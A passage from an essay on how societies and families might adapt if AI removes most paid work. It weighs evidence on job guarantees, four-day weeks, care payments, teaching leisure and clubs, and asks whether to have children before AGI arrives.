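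The market may not divide the work that way on its own. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations using two sets of estimates of how easily each could be automated. With the 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate were the less satisfying and less meaningful ones. With the 2023 estimates, which account for language models, the relationship weakened or even reversed. Teachers and therapists are now among the workers exposed to automation. A government that wanted to keep such jobs for people would have to restrict AI in the fields where it was becoming useful.

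The closest test of a job guarantee took place in the Austrian village where Marie Jahoda had studied unemployment in the early 1930s, after its textile factory closed. In 2020 the public employment service began offering a paid job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that now includes the village. Economists at the University of Oxford randomly assigned people to start earlier or later, and also compared the municipality with similar towns. Participants had more income and security, and reported more structure to their days, more social contact, higher status and a stronger sense of shared purpose. These are close to the benefits Jahoda thought a job gives besides pay. Participants' physical health did not change.

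Civic service is a temporary version, usually for the young. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which the US government ran from 1933 to 1942, employed three million poor men to plant forests, build parks and repair land damaged by drought. It took only unmarried, unemployed men, mostly aged 17 to 25. They lived in camps run by the army, worked 40 hours a week and earned $30 a month, $25 of which went to their families.

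Aizer, Early and colleagues (2024), in *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*, traced about 25,000 enrollees from Colorado and New Mexico through census, military, pension and death records. They could not find a good comparison group of men who had never joined, so they compared men who served longer with men who served less. An additional year of service was associated with 5.2 per cent higher lifetime earnings and about one more year of life. It had no effect on employment or wages in 1940, and the difference in survival appeared only after age 55.

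Men who stayed longer might already have been healthier or more determined. But Aizer and colleagues found that length of service did not depend on whether a man came from a richer or poorer background, and that many men left for arbitrary reasons. They also compared men dismissed because the government no longer needed them with men who had finished their terms and left by choice. The estimated gain in years of life was about the same, but too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

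The benefits seem to have come mostly from food, medical care, schooling and moving to better places. A year in the corps added about an inch to a man's height, which is plausible because many recruits were undernourished and still growing. The programme is therefore good evidence for feeding poor teenagers, but it tells us little about purpose, which could not be measured from the records. Teenagers in a rich post-work society would presumably be well fed already.

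Cost would not be the main obstacle. A place in the Civilian Conservation Corps cost about $18,000 a year in 2022 dollars, and its modern successor, Job Corps, spends roughly twice as much. At the higher figure, a one-year place for each of the roughly four million Americans who turn 18 annually would cost about $150 billion, or about half a per cent of GDP. A service open to both sexes could also introduce young people to possible partners, which the corps's men-only camps did not.

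A harder problem is that people might doubt the value of the work. If a machine could restore the wetland in a week, someone who spends a year on it will know that the job exists for their benefit. Several of the rich volunteers in Ostrander's study had similar doubts about their charity work. Care and teaching might avoid this problem if the people receiving them really preferred a human. A full-time guarantee would protect the benefits of work, but it would leave parents with no more time for their children than they have now.

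### A shorter week

Cutting everyone's hours gradually would keep people in work while giving them more time at home. If a country shortened a 40-hour week by one hour each year, it would reach Keynes's fifteen-hour week in 25 years. Because the change would apply to everyone, nobody would have to give up a job while their friends kept theirs.

The usual trial of shorter working hours is a four-day week on full pay. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* distinguishes this from part-time work, which cuts pay along with hours, and from compressed hours, which fit the same work into fewer days. Employers often call it the 100–80–100 model, because staff get 100 per cent of their pay for 80 per cent of their hours and promise 100 per cent of their previous performance.

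The largest trial of a four-day week covered 2,896 people at 141 companies in six countries, including Ireland and New Zealand. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* (2025) reports that each company spent about eight weeks cutting wasted time, such as unnecessary meetings, before it changed its hours. Six months after the change, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health than they had two weeks before it. About 290 people at 12 companies that kept their usual hours served as a comparison, according to HealthDay's *Four Day Work Week Benefits Workers, Employers, Study Says*. People in the trial worked about five hours a week less on average, and wellbeing improved most among those whose hours fell most.

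The wellbeing gains from a four-day week were still there twelve months after the trial began, and more than 90 per cent of the companies kept the shorter week. Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing* reports that most of the improvement was explained by employees sleeping better, being less tired and feeling more able to do their jobs. But the companies had volunteered, and employees who wanted to keep the extra day off had a reason to give good reports. Nobody has yet run a randomised trial on this scale.

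These companies also shortened the week by working more efficiently, whereas after a takeoff there would be less work to do. Campaign groups ran Britain's 2022 pilot with university researchers (CNN, 2023), and none of the organisations the researchers interviewed had joined because technology had reduced its need for labour.

How people used the extra day matters more for family life. *Working a four-day week boosts employee well-being while preserving productivity* (2023) reports that "life admin", such as shopping and chores, was by far the most popular use in the British pilot, because doing it on the extra day freed the weekend. People also spent more time on hobbies they already had. Some parents of young children saved money on childcare, while parents of older children welcomed time to themselves. Sixty per cent of employees found it easier to combine work with caring for others,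 and 62 per cent with a social life.

In diaries from the same pilot, men's time on childcare rose by nearly 30 per cent, according to WFXB's *During 4 Day Work Week Trial Men Spent More Time on Child Care*, and women's rose by 13 per cent, according to Popular Science's *4-day work week shows big benefits for both workers and employers*. Men usually start from a lower figure, so the percentages exaggerate the difference in hours. If a father spent 10 hours a week on childcare and a mother 20, these increases would add about three hours for him and two and a half for her.

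Interviews elsewhere suggest that people use the extra day off much as they use their weekends. Copenhagen Business School's *Four day working week gives more 'me time'* describes interviews with 36 employees of four Danish companies. Women more often spent the day on shopping, cleaning and laundry, and men on exercise, hobbies or rest. Some people used it to catch up on work. Interviewees rarely mentioned volunteering or local associations, although campaigners for a shorter week often promise more of both. Workplace Insight's *Employees on a four-day week use their extra day off for housework* describes University of Birmingham interviews in which some people did community work, but some had taken a second job.

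Self-reports of free time can mislead. In 2019 Femma, a Belgian women's organisation, cut its full-time week from as much as 36 hours to 30 on full pay. *An organizational working time reduction and its impact on three domains* followed about 60 employees, all but one of them women, who kept time diaries for seven days in each of several rounds. During the trial they felt that they had more free time and that their jobs clashed less with family life, but their leisure stayed at about 2.7 hours a day. Housework rose from 2.0 and 2.2 hours a day in the two rounds before the trial to 2.5 and 2.3 in the two rounds during it. These averages include part-timers whose hours did not fall, so they understate the change for everyone else. A reorganisation of teams also upset some staff that year.

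Japan and South Korea are a better guide to how a whole country would use extra free time than companies that volunteer, because they changed the law for everybody. Japan around 1990 and Korea in the early 2000s cut the standard working week, so employers had to pay overtime after fewer hours. In *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time*, Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh (2011) compared time diaries from before and after and found that the hours went entirely to leisure and to personal care such as sleeping, eating and washing. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Labor or Leisure* (2012), the biggest increases were in television in Japan and grooming in Korea. In *A gift of time*, Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh (2013) concluded that Koreans had also put some of the time into housework. The researchers saw very little sign that people spent more time with their children.

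These countries had long working hours, so tired people may have rested first. Someone who goes from 30 hours to 20 might behave differently. The findings on British fathers are more encouraging, but those fathers worked for employers who cared enough about family life to try a four-day week. In Iceland, about 2,500 public employees cut their week from 40 hours to 35 or 36. They reported better time with their families and a larger part in household tasks, according to *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*. The comparison with workers who kept their hours did not adjust for other differences between the two groups.

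The choice of day off also matters. Some British companies closed for a three-day weekend, while others staggered the days off to stay open. If a wife has Monday off and her husband has Friday off, each can spend the day with the children, but they get no extra time together. Governments could set a common day off, as they do with public holidays, but shops and offices would then be closed when people were free to use them.

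### Paying people to care

Parents who leave paid work lose wages and part of their later pension. Germany offsets some of the pension loss by crediting a parent with three years of contributions, at about the level of an average earner, for each child born since 1992. Its care insurance also pays pension contributions for many people who look after a relative at home. These credits help prevent poverty in old age, but they don't give parents an income of their own while their children are small.

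In 1996 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a broader scheme, a "participation income" for everyone who contributes to society through a job, study, volunteering or caring for children or the old. It would address Stevenson's worry that people will not gain status from family roles unless society recognises those roles, but officials would have to decide what counts as caring. A basic income avoids that intrusion but treats a father raising three children the same as a man who plays games all day.

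Feminists have argued about paying for care since the 1970s, when the Wages for Housework campaign demanded a wage from the state. Its critics feared that the money would confirm housework as women's work and keep women at home. Finland, which pays parents of children under three who do not use public daycare, offers some evidence. Nearly all the long-term recipients are mothers. Where councils topped up the payment, mothers were less likely to have a job, even after the payment ended. Most of those mothers had chosen to take the money, but it lowered their earnings and so made them more dependent on a partner.

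In 1994, the philosopher Nancy Fraser suggested building institutions that assume every worker also has people to care for, rather than paying women for the care they already did or helping them live like men with full-time jobs. Reserved leave for fathers is a small step in that direction. When Quebec introduced five weeks that a father could not transfer to the mother in 2006, and raised the benefit, the share of fathers taking leave rose from about three in ten to about three quarters within a few years. In the years after their leave, those fathers did more of the housework than fathers who had missed the reform, and the mothers did more paid work.

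A takeoff would change this argument, because a mother who stays at home loses less if there are no careers, and a payment to each adult would give her an income whether or not she lived with the father. The division of work at home would still be a problem. In Yanagimoto's Japanese data, new mothers took on far more of it than new fathers, and the Danish interviews suggest that free time alone does not even this out. Designs that might help include paying each parent separately and making part of the payment depend on both of them taking a turn.

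Paying parents to look after children at home could also become strange once machines were good at childcare. If parents lost the money whenever a robot took over, the state would be paying them to refuse help. If they kept it, the payment would in effect be an allowance for having children.

### Teaching children to use free time

Adults may use free time badly because nobody taught them to use it well. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines four common answers to what people will do after work: make art, contemplate, look after each other or play games. It argues that all four fail because they assume that anyone with enough time can take these things seriously. Aristotle regarded leisure as an ability that people acquire through practice in a community. The essay claims that childhood is the time to acquire it, and that the adults who will lose their jobs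 in the next twenty years are already formed.

Its best evidence is about reading. It reports that attitudes in late adolescence explain a third of the variation in how much people read forty years later. That is a strong link over so long a period, but it leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained. The link is also a correlation, and children who love books may have had bookish parents and a lasting temperament, in which case giving reluctant pupils more novels would not make them read as much in adulthood. Most of these people will have had jobs for much of those forty years, so the figure cannot show how much they would have read without work.

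The essay's evidence on art is a problem for the lessons it proposes. In a Brazilian study of nearly 675,000 university applicants, those applying for artistic courses were far more likely to cite personal taste and fulfilment than external rewards as their motive. The essay concludes that the drive to make art is a stable trait that some people have and others do not. If so, neither lessons nor free time would create it. But applicants who choose a badly paid career will naturally say they love it, so the study reveals little about everyone else. The finding that only 2 per cent of Americans centre their lives on art is also weak evidence, because few people can earn a living from it.

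An experiment in Houston tested the effect of arts lessons more directly, using a lottery to decide which of 42 schools got extra arts teaching first. Pupils at the schools chosen first got into less trouble, wrote better and showed somewhat more compassion for others. This makes a good case for arts lessons, but the study ended far too soon to show how the children would spend their leisure as adults.

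The essay's discussion of care comes closest to the forecast about family life. Its writer thinks care may be the most meaningful activity open to ordinary people. But the writer also thinks that paying real attention to someone else takes practice, and that people who care because they have nothing else to do will burn out. The experience of grandparents who become a child's main carers through a family crisis, and of mothers who are at home but want a job, partly supports this. The writer adds that when a society names an official source of meaning, such as the Soviet worker's labour, people start to do it for show. A government that declared childrearing the new purpose of life might spoil it in the same way.

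The essay implies that schools would spend more time on music, crafts, sport, long books and argument, and less on exams that rank future employees. One reader objected that schools already try to do most of this through teams, clubs and inquiry-based lessons, and asked what would happen to people who found meaning in ordinary things and did not want to excel. The writer, who runs an organisation that teaches Socratic dialogue in New Mexico, admits that only 44 per cent of older pupils there read at their grade level and has considered switching to teaching literacy. The writer also concedes that good mentors are much harder to provide on a large scale than cash payments. That is a serious limit, though a takeoff might leave many unemployed teachers and craftsmen available as mentors.

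Parents have to choose how to educate their children before schools adapt to AI. In *Why we're still doing normal school*, Julia Wise writes that her children's school is preparing them for roughly the world of 2019, which she finds absurd because she expects AI to change work and daily life a great deal before they grow up. She would prefer something more flexible, with a good tutor and plenty of time outdoors. But she keeps them in school, partly because they see their friends there and did not seem happier at home during the pandemic, and tries to fit gardening, exploring and similar projects around it. Her children get from school much of what Jahoda thought adults get from work.

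### Clubs, meeting places and the norm to work

Spence (2026) argues in *The Future of Leisure* that freed time becomes real leisure only if something provides structure, income and status. Otherwise, he thinks, online platforms will capture it, access to it will depend on class, or people will turn it into more work. *What Will We Do?* suggests choirs, amateur orchestras, sports leagues, craft guilds and volunteer fire departments, where members learn from each other and rely on each other to turn up.

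Researchers in San Francisco randomly assigned 12 centres for older people to start a choir either immediately or six months later. Among nearly 400 participants, those who sang became less lonely and more interested in life, although their memory and physical strength did not improve. Volunteering for as little as an hour a week also benefited older people's health and sense of purpose. People chose to take part in both cases, so opening more clubs will help those who would like to go but may do little for a young man who plays games alone for several hours a day.

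Clubs could also help single people to meet, which money does less reliably. In 1984 Singapore's government set up an agency to organise social events for unmarried graduates, and it later extended such efforts to other people. Births kept falling, to just under one per woman in 2023. The events may have been too small to offset the effects of long working hours and expensive housing, so the decline is weak evidence against helping people to meet.

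Collier's examples give a reason to be careful about which clubs to support. The Junior League gave rich women structure, company and a purpose, but it excluded other women. A choir or volunteer fire crew that takes anyone who practises is less likely to become exclusive, because members earn their place by what they do. Public money could go only to groups with open membership, though people would still form private ones.

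None of this removes the shame of having no job while others expect one. O'Neill and colleagues want societies to tie identity to something other than paid work, and they point to retirees, who they say turn to community, care, learning and nature. In American time diaries, most of retirees' extra leisure goes to television. But retirees are no longer expected to work, which is probably why unemployed people tend to feel better once they retire. A government could gradually lower the retirement age as machines took over, so that more people had an accepted reason not to work. The drawback is that older people would get free time first, while couples who might have children kept their jobs.

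A job guarantee, by contrast, could make the norm of paid work harsher for people who would rather stay at home with a child, because anyone who refuses a job has no excuse once the state offers one to everyone. Counting childcare as a guaranteed job would soften this and bring the proposal close to Atkinson's participation income.

### Children before or after AGI

Some people who expect AGI soon are already deciding whether to marry and have children before it arrives. They are unusual, since most of them have written for forums where that expectation is common, but many more people would face the same decision if it spread.

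In *Til death or the Singularity*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI systems taking over, argues that a couple marrying now should expect about ten years together. She thinks there will probably be millions or billions of AI agents better than the best humans at everything within seven or eight years. At 31, she puts the chance that AI will kill her before she is 40 at one in six. If she survives, she expects technology that could halt ageing or copy a mind into a computer, and she doubts that couples can sensibly promise how they will respond to that. So she suggests vows that last until death or the Singularity, the period of extremely fast change that AI would bring.

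Cotra expects many couples to face good reasons to part, including AI partners that suit each of them perfectly, which counts against the forecast of a future centred on love. She still thinks a short marriage is worth having because the coming years will be intense, and compares it to a wedding before a war. Couples who worry about parting could promise each other one ordinary lifetime of about fifty years, an option she mentions, though this might hold back a partner who wanted to change more.

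Wise thinks a reasonably happy life is better for a child than none, even if it is short. She doubts anyone knows how happy babies are, but believes most children are enjoying themselves by about the age of one, so she thinks five, ten or twenty years would be worth having. She admits this assumes the worst outcome is death, not a life of suffering. One reader questioned whether the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and their children, would all agree. Wise now takes more trips with her children, even when they miss school.

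In *Would you have a baby in 2024?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter says that children make parents less happy at first and happier later, so someone with very short AI timelines might reasonably decide not to have them. A mother expecting her second child had once reasoned the same way, but a month after her first was born, she felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. In the study by Kearney and colleagues, young childless adults also valued children less than parents did.

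Others delay because they think their work matters more for now. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, wanted a child around 2016 but decided to wait because she expected advanced AI soon and was working on AI safety. She consulted friends and believed she had made peace with the decision. Later she felt low and struggled to care about much, which she attributes partly to that choice. She now warns people, especially those near the end of their fertile years, against planning to have children after the Singularity if they only half believe the plan. A commenter replied that making AI safe is a way of protecting one's future family, so people should not treat the two as belonging to different worlds. Salamon accepted that there is only one world, but said a person can agree with an argument and still suffer from acting on it.

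The post *Mourning a life without AI* argues that AGI will derail everyone's life plans, and its Substack subtitle says the writer will not get to raise a family. A reply estimated a chance of over 90 per cent that anyone who wants to and tries can raise biological children to adulthood in a fairly normal way. It added that parents in the past also raised children for a world very unlike their own.

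Neither side can know when AGI will arrive, but a woman can be fairly sure when she will need medical help to conceive. A woman who is 30 now, for example, could have a baby at 32.

| | Takeoff in 2032 goes well | No takeoff before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a child in 2028 | Child is four, and the parents have free time for the rest of childhood | An ordinary family with jobs |
| Waits for the takeoff | Can try at 36 or later, with more money and time | Is 54, and has probably missed the chance |

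Waiting to learn more usually helps people decide, but here the information is likely to come too late. The median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply about a one in five chance that AGI arrives before 2039. This woman would be 43 that year, when having a child is much harder than at 32, and generous payments to families might not come until years later. If Anthropic's staff are right about 2030, she loses much less by waiting.

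The main argument on the other side is the risk of catastrophe. If she thinks a takeoff would probably kill everyone, the question is whether a child's few years would be worth living, and Wise and her critics disagree about that. A small risk of catastrophe changes the comparison much less than a large one.

She could also rely on medicine. If AI soon halts ageing, as Cotra thinks it might, the biological limit disappears, but she would then need an early takeoff for both the free time and the treatment. Freezing her eggs at 30 does not depend on any forecast and improves her chance of having a baby later, though it does not guarantee one. Her partner can usually wait longer, so they may disagree about when to start even if they agree about AI.
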